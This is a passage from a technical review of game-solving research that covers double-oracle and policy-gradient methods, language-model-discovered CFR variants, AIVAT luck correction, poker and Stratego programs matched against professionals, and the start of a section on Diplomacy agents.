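### When a few strategies are enough

CFR in its basic form works through the whole game, including situations that good players would never reach. The double-oracle method tries to avoid this work. It first finds an equilibrium of a restricted game in which each player may use only a few strategies. It then computes each player's best response in the full game. If a best response beats the current solution, the method adds it to the restricted game and solves again. Once neither player can do better, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game, even if most strategies were never added.

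In rock-paper-scissors, a double oracle that starts with rock adds paper, then scissors, and then stops, having included the whole game. If the game also had 97 moves that lose to all three of these, the double oracle would still stop with those three, while an algorithm that covers the whole game would have to consider 100 moves on every pass. The method should do best when some equilibrium has a small support, which is the set of strategies it plays with positive probability.

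In *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014) tested their double-oracle algorithm on three kinds of game. Earlier versions of the method added complete strategies, which specify an action at every information set. Theirs adds sequences of a player's own actions, which take far less memory. They mainly compared it with linear programming, which writes the entire game as one optimization problem and solves it exactly.

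In one of the games, which models a border patrol, an evader tries to cross a small network of locations while a defender moves two patrol units. Neither side sees the other, but the evader leaves tracks that a patrol may find later. The evader can cover its tracks by moving at half speed. Although the network is small, the units all move at once, so the game tree can have about 10^11 nodes. The table shows phantom tic-tac-toe and one version each of the border patrol game and a simplified poker game based on Leduc. The double oracle times are for its fastest variant.

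| Game | Linear programming | Double oracle | Share of all sequences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border patrol, seven turns | 352 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.3% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | ran out of memory | 4.9 hours | 0.3% |
| Simplified poker, up to four raises | 278 seconds | 183 seconds | 1.8% |

The gap was even wider on a more densely connected patrol network, where linear programming took almost 100 seconds for six turns and ran out of memory at seven. The double oracle solved the seven-turn game in under 5 seconds. In phantom tic-tac-toe, setting the double oracle to try plausible moves first cut its time to about two hours.

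In poker the double oracle had little advantage in speed, and linear programming was often faster on the smaller versions. Poker equilibria use a larger share of the game's sequences, around 5 percent in the larger versions, so the double oracle needs many rounds to collect them. Bošanský and colleagues enlarged the poker game in two ways, by allowing more raises and by allowing more bet sizes. The share fell to roughly 2.5 percent both times, but the double oracle overtook linear programming only when there were more raises, so the share alone doesn't explain the difference in speed. With more bet sizes the double oracle tended to be slower, though it could still solve the largest version, for which linear programming ran out of memory. The researchers suspect that long games suit the double oracle because one best response then adds several useful actions at once.

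They also compared the double oracle with CFR. In the patrol game, CFR quickly learned to play well in most situations but still had an error of 0.016 after an hour, in a game worth a third of a point, long after the double oracle had found an exact solution. This was ordinary CFR, which is far less accurate than its successors after the same number of passes, as the first table shows. CFR also ran out of memory on phantom tic-tac-toe, because this version stored the complete game tree. Rudolph and colleagues later ran CFR on the same game by calculating payoffs as needed instead of storing them. Some of CFR's poor results in 2014 therefore came from the version and program used, and might not recur today.

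### Policy gradients on larger games

When tables of regrets no longer fit in memory, researchers train neural networks instead. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so for a decade many researchers adapted fictitious play, the double oracle and CFR to neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues asked whether this added complexity helps.

The simpler alternative is a policy-gradient method, which plays games against itself and adjusts the network to make successful actions more likely. In one such method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the new strategy π at a decision is the one that maximizes

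average value of π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_old).

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first penalty keeps the strategy close to a reference ρ, usually equal probabilities for all actions, and the second keeps it close to the previous strategy. Against the earlier player, who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper is worth +0.25 points per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. Without the penalties, the new strategy would always throw paper, which loses 1 point per round to its best response, scissors. With α at 1 and equal probabilities as the reference, the strategy settles at 42 percent paper, 33 percent rock and 25 percent scissors, which loses only 0.09 points per round to its best response.

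Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used training methods in AI, has similar features. It usually includes a bonus for randomness, and it limits how much the strategy can change at once. Papers on imperfect-information games had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that nobody had tuned it properly for these games.

The researchers needed games that were large but still allowed exact measurement, so they chose both forms of phantom tic-tac-toe, both forms of Dark Hex, and Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such research, ran out of memory on all five, even on a machine with 256 gigabytes. The researchers therefore wrote and released a tool called exp-a-spiel, which represents a game about a thousand times more compactly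 than its full tree and computes a best response in under a minute on the same machine.

They compared seven algorithms:

- **Policy-gradient methods:** MMD, PPO and a variant of PPO called PPG.
- **Specialized methods:** NFSP, based on fictitious play; PSRO, based on the double oracle; and ESCHER, based on CFR.
- **R-NaD:** the method behind Perolat and colleagues' Stratego program, which has features of both groups.

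For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds. This came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

None of the four other methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally well. ESCHER was uncompetitive on every game. PSRO did badly on most games but sometimes found an exact equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex, where a single winning strategy is enough. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Matches between the trained agents gave similar results.

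The size of PPO's bonus for randomness explains much of why earlier papers found the algorithm so weak. The bonus worked best at values between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults suit single-player tasks, where randomness is useful mainly for exploring early in training. In an imperfect-information game, the finished strategy often has to be random as well.

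Rudolph and colleagues also criticize the usual ways of comparing algorithms. Their survey of earlier work found that most papers measured exact exploitability only on Leduc or similarly small games, the largest with 24,576 information sets. An algorithm succeeds on Leduc by learning nearly exact probabilities for a few recurring situations, but in a large game it has to play reasonably well in a vast number of situations it has never met. Head-to-head matches can use large games, but algorithm A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and different papers use different opponents. Many algorithms could be called the best by one of these measures.

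The researchers acknowledge limits to their results. Four of their five games are much alike, and the algorithms' ranking varied even among the five. They tested one algorithm from each specialized family, using the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. For example, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, a paper from later in 2025, combines neural networks with discounting and prediction. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. Because the researchers were tuning methods they expected to lose, they published every run so that others could check their work.

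Policy gradients are still not better than CFR in games where a table fits in memory. In a check of the MMD program, the agents had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. The best table-based solvers reached less than a hundredth of that. The experiment shows which neural method to prefer when tables are impractical, as they are in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues later used the policy-gradient approach to build Ataraxos, a Stratego program.

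### Replies and follow-ups

Later papers have mostly accepted the result and tried to improve on it. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked why R-NaD had lost. R-NaD trains in rounds, and after each round it makes the latest strategy the new reference. This addresses a weakness of MMD, which, with a fixed reference and a fixed α, is permanently pulled away from the equilibrium unless the reference happens to be one. Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD had lost because of the less familiar update rule it uses within each round, not because of the rounds themselves.

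They kept the rounds and used a standard policy gradient within each. They proved that an idealized version moves strictly closer to equilibrium each round, but the proof does not cover the neural-network version. In Leduc, Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, their method was about as exploitable as earlier methods or less so.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found another problem with PPO. PPO estimates how good an action was from what happened afterward, including moves that the players chose at random. In chess-like games this noise fades as players settle on the best move, but in these games it persists. Their method, VRPO, averages over the moves that players could have made next instead of using only the one they made. On three of the five games, VRPO was at least 15 percent less exploitable than PPO, MMD and two other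 policy-gradient methods.

Those baselines had also done better than in Rudolph and colleagues' experiment. Fan and Farina attribute the improvement to tuning, but they also trained on about four million complete games, probably well over 10 million steps. More training or better settings can evidently affect results more than the choice between two policy-gradient methods, so a 15 percent lead may not last.

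Changing the type of game had a larger effect. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) tested games in which a player can choose any number in a range, such as the size of a bet. PPO normally draws this number from a single bell curve, which cannot represent a strategy that mixes small bets with large ones. For this reason, PPO could not represent the equilibrium well enough in three of the four sequential games, including a version of Kuhn poker. PSRO, which had done badly in the 2025 comparison, adds another bell curve to its mixture every round, and this eventually brought it closer to equilibrium than the paper's policy-gradient method. But the paper's method reached strong strategies much sooner, so the ranking also depends on how long training lasts.

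### Solvers designed by language models

If an algorithm's rank depends on the test games, an automatic search for algorithms could fit those games too closely. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the highest-scoring versions survive. The model could change how CFR accumulates regret, how it turns regret into a strategy and how it averages strategies. The score was exploitability after 1,000 passes on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with one five-sided die per player.

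The researchers then tested the resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, on 14 other games. Compared with algorithms including DCFR and PCFR+, it had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games overall and ranked in the top three on the rest.

The team removed the algorithm's components one at a time to see which mattered. Without the component that tracks how much regrets fluctuate, exploitability was typically about seven times higher on the four training games but only 7 percent higher on the held-out games, so this component helped mainly on the games used to score the search. Discounting, prediction, and a rule that leaves the first 500 passes out of the average strategy mattered on both sets of games. Removing that rule made exploitability about 100 times higher on the held-out games.

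The team then built a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, around these three components. It was about six times more exploitable than VAD-CFR on the training games but about a quarter less exploitable on the held-out ones. A researcher who compared the two only on the training games would have chosen VAD-CFR, even though it did worse on the held-out games.

Two of the three components refine ideas from DCFR and PCFR+. The new discounting formula is fairly close to DCFR's, although Li and colleagues describe it as extreme. The new formula multiplies negative totals by one half on the first pass and by one third on the thousandth, while DCFR uses one half throughout. The 500-pass rule seems less likely to generalize, because 500 is exactly half the length of the runs used to score candidates in the search, and the best number could be different for longer runs.

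The held-out games were also fairly similar to the training games. Many were larger versions of training games, such as Leduc with three players or Goofspiel with five cards, though Battleship and Blotto, a game of dividing forces among battlefields, were new. All had fewer than 350,000 information sets, far fewer than the games in the 2025 comparison. The results come from a single run of the search.

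A second paper from the group, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), used a much broader set of games. This time the language models designed programs that search ahead during play, using 50 training games. The researchers tested the search methods on 19 held-out games and 360 computer-generated ones. The new methods ranked higher than a standard search method on 62 percent of the held-out games and 70 percent of the generated ones.

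Those rankings came from matches. The researchers also measured exploitability, which the search for programs had never tried to reduce, in Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice. The best version had an exploitability of 0.91 in Leduc, much better than the 2.38 that Murgoci and colleagues found for random play but still far from equilibrium.

Adding a component that guessed an opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions, much as a good human player would, made worst-case play worse. Exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The researchers attribute this to a best response being able to exploit the program's guesses by acting deceptively. The same kind of guess is safe for Local Best Response because it can look up its opponent's exact strategy.

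## Matches against human experts in poker and Stratego

Researchers can match a program against people even when they cannot calculate its exploitability, because a match requires neither a small game nor access to the program's strategy. The main problem is variance. Over a few thousand hands of poker, the cards affect a player's score far more than skill does, and few professionals will play hundreds of thousands of hands.

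### How many hands a match needs

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, simulated a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. The result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds, so the average over *n* hands has a standard error of 13/√*n* big blinds. A sizable professional edge is 0.05 big blinds per hand, or 5 per 100 hands, and the usual statistical test requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Setting 1.96 × 13/√*n* equal to 0.05 gives about 260,000 hands. With that many hands, a program with that edge would pass the test only half the time, because its score is as likely to fall below the true edge as above it. An 80 percent chance of passing takes about twice as many hands.

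In 2015, four professionals beat Claudico, a leading program of the time, by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider this a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as on the edge of statistical significance. If a hand has a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, the standard error over the match is 46 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the margin was only about two standard errors.

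The table gives the number of hands needed for an edge to equal 1.96 standard errors. The last column uses AIVAT, a method for removing luck from the score.

| True edge, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Hands needed when counting chips | Hands needed with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 260,000 | 25,000 |
| 150 | 29,000 | 2,800 |
| 500 | 2,600 | 250 |

### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, starts from a value function, which estimates what each situation is worth to the program. Suppose one card is still to come and one card in four helps the program. The value function values the program's position at +80 chips if the card helps and −20 if it doesn't, which averages to +5 before the card is dealt. AIVAT then subtracts 75 chips from the program's result for the hand if the card helps, or adds 25 if it doesn't.

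Over many hands, these corrections average to 0.25 × (−75) + 0.75 × 25, which is zero. They would average to zero even if the estimates of +80 and −20 were badly wrong, because AIVAT subtracts each estimate from the average of the same estimates. A poor value function removes less luck but doesn't favor either player.

AIVAT treats the program's own random choices in the same way. If the program bluffs one time in three, the researchers know that probability and can correct for whether it happened to bluff in a given hand. They cannot do this for the human's choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

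The human cannot see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. AIVAT therefore also averages the result over every pair the program could have held, weighting each pair by how likely the program was to take the same actions with it.

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8 percent in Leduc hold'em, using a nearly exact value function and knowledge of only one player's strategy. In no-limit hold'em, with a rough value function, it cut the standard deviation from 13 big blinds to about 4. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the no-limit match would need only about a tenth as many hands.

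The method is unbiased only if researchers fix the value function before they see the hands. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this rule, using 10,000 published hands of six-player poker. When they adjusted the value function to make the results as uniform as possible, all 14 participants appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths per hand, even though one player's winnings are another's losses. Other adjustments produced overwhelming statistical evidence that each participant had won, and equally strong evidence that each had lost. Kim and Sandholm know of no published match in which researchers made this mistake.

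### Re-solving part of the game during play

Claudico followed a strategy computed in advance for a simplified version of poker. DeepStack and Libratus, which beat professionals soon afterward, also computed strategy during the hand, using their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far.

A chess program can analyze a position without knowing how it arose, but a poker program cannot, because the right play depends on how it would have played its other possible hands earlier on. In the bluffing example given earlier, where a player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, one in three bets should be a bluff. If a program has the unbeatable hand 40 percent of the time when it reaches this point, it should bluff with a third of its worthless hands. If it has the unbeatable hand only 20 percent of the time, it should bluff with an eighth of them.

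DeepStack therefore keeps two lists between decisions. The first is its range, the probability that it holds each possible pair of cards given how it has played so far. The second gives, for each pair the opponent might hold, the amount that pair could expect to win under the strategy DeepStack last computed. When it must act, DeepStack looks for a strategy for the rest of the hand that gives no opposing pair more than its listed amount. An opponent then gains nothing by having played an unusual set of hands to reach this situation. DeepStack uses the new strategy for one action, updates both lists and discards the strategy.

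Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. It is practical only because DeepStack's short lookahead and neural network cut the problem from more than 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces that further to about 10^7, which a single graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

Libratus combines the old approach of solving a simplified game in advance with the new one of solving parts of the game during play. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a "blueprint" strategy for the simplified game. The blueprint is detailed for the early rounds and approximate for the later ones. When play reaches a later round, Libratus builds a finer model of the remaining game and solves it. Like DeepStack, it takes the rest of the strategy into account when it does this.

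In hold'em, each of DeepStack's lists has at most 1,326 entries, but a list of Stratego arrangements would have more than 10^33. A computer that checked a billion entries per second would need about 30 million billion years to go through the Stratego list once, and re-solving requires many passes for every decision.

### DeepStack and Libratus against professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped Moravčík and colleagues recruit 33 self-described professional players from 17 countries. Each had four weeks in late 2016 to play 3,000 hands online against DeepStack. The three best performers among those who finished received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

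DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, slightly more than four standard errors above zero. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 big blinds per hand, twice the simulated figure, probably in part because the stacks were twice as deep. With that much variation, a win rate calculated from the chip count of a single 3,000-hand match has a standard error of more than 450 thousandths, so it is weak evidence about an individual opponent. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85 percent, which is equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands. It put DeepStack's win rate at 486 thousandths, more than 20 standard errors above zero.

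Only 11 of the 33 players finished. DeepStack won an estimated 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand against them, and more against those who dropped out. The prizes gave a player who was far behind little reason to continue or to concentrate. Ten of the 11 lost by a statistically significant margin. The eleventh, who did best, lost by an estimated 70 thousandths, which could have been chance. The match leaves no doubt that DeepStack beats professionals of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that the program would beat the strongest specialists in two-player poker.

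In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four such specialists, who competed for shares of $200,000. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that the program won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), or 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a statistical significance of 99.98 percent. This corresponds to a standard error of about 40 thousandths, so the true margin was probably between 70 and 225 thousandths. DeepStack's margin was larger, but the two programs' opponents differed too much for the margins to show which program was stronger.

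The specialists had nearly three weeks to look for weaknesses, but Libratus was changing too. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017) describes a self-improvement module that added to the blueprint in response to the opponents' behavior. *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017), from PSC, the supercomputing center that ran the program, describes this as fixing potential weaknesses during the competition. The result therefore applies to a program that was updated during the match, and a fixed copy of the January 11 version might have done worse by the end.

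### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus extended this work to six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy offers no guarantee against losing, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes largely from its match results.

In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The 13 who took part had each won more than $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study one another's habits and those of Pluribus, which did not adapt to its opponents.

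Pluribus lost chips overall. Kim and Sandholm list several estimates of its win rate from the same hands, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Method | What it corrects for | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | nothing | −70 | 88 |
| Linear value function learned from the hands | luck of the cards | −98 | 85 |
| Kim and Sandholm's method, which gives uncertain estimates less weight | luck of the cards | −22 | 75 |
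| AIVAT | luck of the cards and of Pluribus's own choices | +48 | 25 |

The chip count is about what one would expect if Pluribus were a modest winner that had an unlucky fortnight. But the published claim that Pluribus was winning depends on AIVAT, which requires the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Outsiders don't have those probabilities and cannot get a statistically significant result from the published hands. AIVAT's estimate is only 1.92 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning, but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test.

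A second experiment instead put one professional against five copies of Pluribus. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Darren Elias, who held the record for World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who had won six World Series of Poker events, each played 5,000 hands and lost. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand in this format, and that Ferguson lost by 25.

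*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm) concludes that Pluribus is stronger than top human professionals. The evidence makes this likely, but it is statistically much weaker than the evidence for DeepStack or Libratus, because Pluribus had a smaller edge and played fewer hands.

### DeepNash and the meaning of "human expert level"

DeepNash, Google DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, does not search, so it does not need to list possible arrangements. A neural network takes the board and recent moves as input and outputs a probability for each action. Perolat and colleagues trained it through self-play with Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which is designed to stop strategies from circling around an equilibrium without reaching it.

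In each round, when a player takes an action, the player's reward falls by η × log(π/ρ) and the opponent's rises by the same amount. Here π is the player's probability of taking that action, ρ is the current reference strategy's probability of taking it, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The players then raise the probability of actions that do better than their average and lower the rest. Without the penalty, this process could cycle forever. With it, the process settles at a single point, which becomes the next reference.

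Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins a point if the choices match, and the other wins a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. With η at 0.2 and a reference that chooses heads 99.9 percent of the time, in the first round one player settles on heads 90 percent of the time and the other 26 percent. Repeating the calculation from there gives 47 and 39 percent in the second round, and 48 and 50 percent in the third. In small games like this one, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium. DeepNash approximates the process with a neural network and also filters out very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

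DeepNash won more than 97 percent of its games against eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Because 50 games is a small sample, its long-run win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent.

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) said in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that DeepNash had reached a "human expert level". Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, expected DeepNash to do very well if it could enter the human world championship.

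Sokota and colleagues later pointed out how much information the phrase omitted. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25. DeepNash's opponents there were much weaker than the best players. These opponents didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit again in the next game.

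DeepNash met stronger opposition in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, where it won 19 games and lost 9. Its win rate fell from 84 to 68 percent. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, which its Gravon ranking had not indicated.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, restores search without listing every arrangement. It has three parts:

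- **Policy and value.** One network arranges the 40 pieces and another chooses moves. Both also estimate the chance of winning. They learn through self-play, with large updates and strong penalties against predictable play at first and smaller ones later.
- **Belief.** Another network learns from the program's own games, where the true position is known, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It guesses them one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, so each sample is a complete and plausible arrangement.
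- **Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos samples arrangements from the belief network. It tries its candidate moves in these positions, lets its move network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the estimated chances of winning. It then makes a single learning update, of the magnetic mirror descent kind, for the current decision only, and picks its move from the resulting probabilities.

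A search with 1,000 of these playouts took about 1.3 seconds per move. In tests, it raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2,095 to 2,218, which corresponds to winning about two games in three against the version without search. Replacing the belief network with guesses based on the assumption that the opponent plays at random lowered the rating to 2,148.

Without the penalty that keeps this update close to the original network's choices, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the rating of the program without search. In the playouts, the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so a search that relies on them completely learns to exploit habits that other opponents don't have.

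Training used 16 graphics processors for a week and 4 more for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at similar prices. They offered to set up a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and 15-time Dutch champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The researchers paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and told him that the program would not adapt to his play, which meant he could keep exploiting any weakness he found.

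Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the games had been independent and the players equal, the chance of such a one-sided result in the 16 decisive games would have been less than 1 in 3,800. Sokota and colleagues stress that the games were far from independent, because Niemeijer was learning from each one. But his learning should have helped him, and de Boer considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program.

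Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 demonstration games against Ataraxos and won two. These games covered a wider range of styles than the series against Niemeijer, although the players had much less time to study the program.

Games against other programs would not have shown the difference between Ataraxos and DeepNash. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five programs that DeepNash had also beaten. Sokota and colleagues regard that test only as a check that a new program basically works.

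### The same method in other games

In Barrage Stratego, where each side has only 8 pieces, single games depend more on luck. Ataraxos therefore played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time world champion. The belief network wasn't ready at the start, so the first three series tested the program without search.

| Opponent and world rank | Version of Ataraxos | Wins | Losses | Draws |
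|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, 4th | without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, 3rd | without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | with search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first series against Niemeijer is weak evidence on its own, since a player equal to Niemeijer would do at least as well in about 28 percent of such series. The second is stronger evidence, because Niemeijer lost by more despite having 50 games' experience of the program's style and of how it arranged its pieces, which had not changed.

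The tests in two card games involved no human players. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and work together toward a perfect score of 25. Ataraxos set new records with two to five players and reached a perfect score in 78 percent of two-player games. In dou dizhu, a Chinese game in which two players team up against a third, it beat each of the two leading programs over 10,000 deals, with the sides swapped to even out the luck of the cards. These results show that the method works beyond two-player zero-sum games, but not how well it would do with human partners in Hanabi or against expert dou dizhu players.

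### Two months on a public ladder

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested their agent on a public ranking, which offers far more opponents than a match. In Generals.io, two players move armies on a grid at the same time, twice a second, and try to capture each other's base. They see only the cells next to their own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs through plain self-play with PPO, a common policy-gradient method.

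The researchers entered the finished agent in the public two-player ranking for two months from April 2026, without changing it. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 percent, and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 88 percent of games against people rated below 80 and 70 percent against those rated 100 or more.

Two opponents shared the highest human rating of that period. With a few later games included, the agent beat one 189–67 and the other 32–18. The first record is very unlikely to be luck, while a player only as strong as the second opponent would do at least as well as 32–18 about 3 percent of the time.

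Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's rating from all 173,776 ranked games of the period. The agent came first under every method, but the certainty of that result depended on how much weight recent games received. The chance that someone else was at least as good was 0.3 percent when ratings reflected roughly the last 40 games. It rose to 25 percent when they reflected only the last 10 or so, because among thousands of players somebody is usually on a lucky run.

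Nobody paid these opponents to look for weaknesses, and the ranking system chose most of the pairings. But the design covers many styles of play, and the regular players had plenty of time to adapt. The opponent who lost 189–67 played 256 games against the same fixed agent, many more than Niemeijer played against Ataraxos at classic Stratego.

### How much experts can find

Niemeijer was a single opponent, and Libratus faced only four specialists. A few opponents over a few weeks can explore only a small part of what a program might do, but experts don't sample its play at random. They notice patterns and return to whatever works, and a series like Niemeijer's gives them money, time and a program that doesn't change. Comparing DeepNash's opponents on Gravon with those at the world championship shows how much can be learned from stronger players.

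The professionals who beat Claudico won 0.091 big blinds per hand, while Local Best Response won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of four similar programs. Local Best Response could look up a program's probabilities, which no person could do, and Claudico may have been harder to exploit than those four. Even so, the gap is so large that the professionals probably found only a small part of Claudico's weaknesses, despite playing 80,000 hands with a prize at stake.

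Similarly, human Go experts learned the ring attack on KataGo after a trained adversarial program had found it. A long series against paid experts is therefore good evidence that people won't soon find a way to beat a program, unless they learn one from a computer search.

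## Agents built for Diplomacy and tested among human players

An equilibrium strategy does not give a player the same protection in Diplomacy as in two-player poker and Stratego, because any two players can join forces against a third. A strategy's success depends on what the other six players expect and whom they trust, so researchers building Diplomacy programs had to learn how people play as well as how to beat them.

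### Why an equilibrium no longer protects a player

In a simple game, three players, A, B and C, each secretly name one of the others. If two players name each other, they get half a point each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, all three get a third of a point. It is an equilibrium for A and B to name each other, since neither can get more than half a point and C can't change the result. The same is true for A and C, and for B and C.

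In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium is worth the same to a given player. This isn't true of a three-player game in which each player names another, and two who name each other get half a point each. A gets half a point in an equilibrium where it is in the pair and nothing in one where it isn't. Strategies from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium when combined. If A names B, B names C, and C names A, each is following a strategy from some equilibrium, but nobody forms a pair, and each could have got half a point by naming the player who named it.

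Exploitability doesn't help A choose a strategy either. No matter who A names, B and C can name each other and leave A with nothing, so all of A's strategies have the same worst case.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the six-player poker program Pluribus, give the example of lemonade sellers who each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. With three sellers and a ring numbered like a clock, 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, but so is 1, 5 and 9, or any other even spacing. If each seller follows a different equilibrium and they take 12, 5 and 10, the first and third end up only two hours apart.

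Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. When Brown and Sandholm wrote, nobody knew an efficient way to find them in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one when you add a dummy player who absorbs the gains and losses. The researchers therefore gave up equilibrium as a goal and aimed for a program that beat people in practice.

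Pluribus learned poker entirely through self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in their paper on Cicero, a program that negotiates in English, that this may have worked because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. Cooperation requires shared conventions, and self-play may settle on conventions that no human uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since programs that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained.

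### Learning from human games

A Diplomacy unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units can choose from about 12 million combinations. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette and colleagues narrowed the choice by training a neural network, DipNet, to imitate people's moves in recorded games. According to *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, DipNet beat the best earlier programs by a wide margin. Most of those programs relied on handwritten rules and played far worse than people.

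Paquette and colleagues also tried to improve their program through self-play. The new version was stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people. Anthony and colleagues (2020) tried to limit this drift away from human play with best response policy iteration, a variation on fictitious play in which a network learns from approximate best responses to its own earlier strategies. Their program did better than pure imitation, both when one copy played six imitators and when six copies played one imitator.

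Gray and colleagues (2020) kept the human-trained network unchanged and added search during play. On each turn, their program, SearchBot, used the network to propose plausible orders for every player. A second network, also trained on human games, estimated how good the resulting positions were for each player. SearchBot then used regret matching, the rule CFR is based on, to look for an equilibrium among the proposed orders.

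In 2021, Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown trained a program, DORA, without any human games. It started with random networks and played against itself, searching for an equilibrium on every turn. It then adjusted its estimate of each position's value toward the average value of the positions that followed, and trained the network that proposes orders to suggest those found in equilibrium. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it did very well among copies of itself but poorly among programs that played like people.

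The two-player result shows that DORA could master the tactics. In the seven-player game, its play relied on the other players following conventions that only DORA used.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but made it costly to depart from human habits. In their method, piKL, which originated in earlier work by Jacob and colleagues, each player chooses a strategy π to maximize

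*u*(π, π_others) − λ × KL(π, τ).

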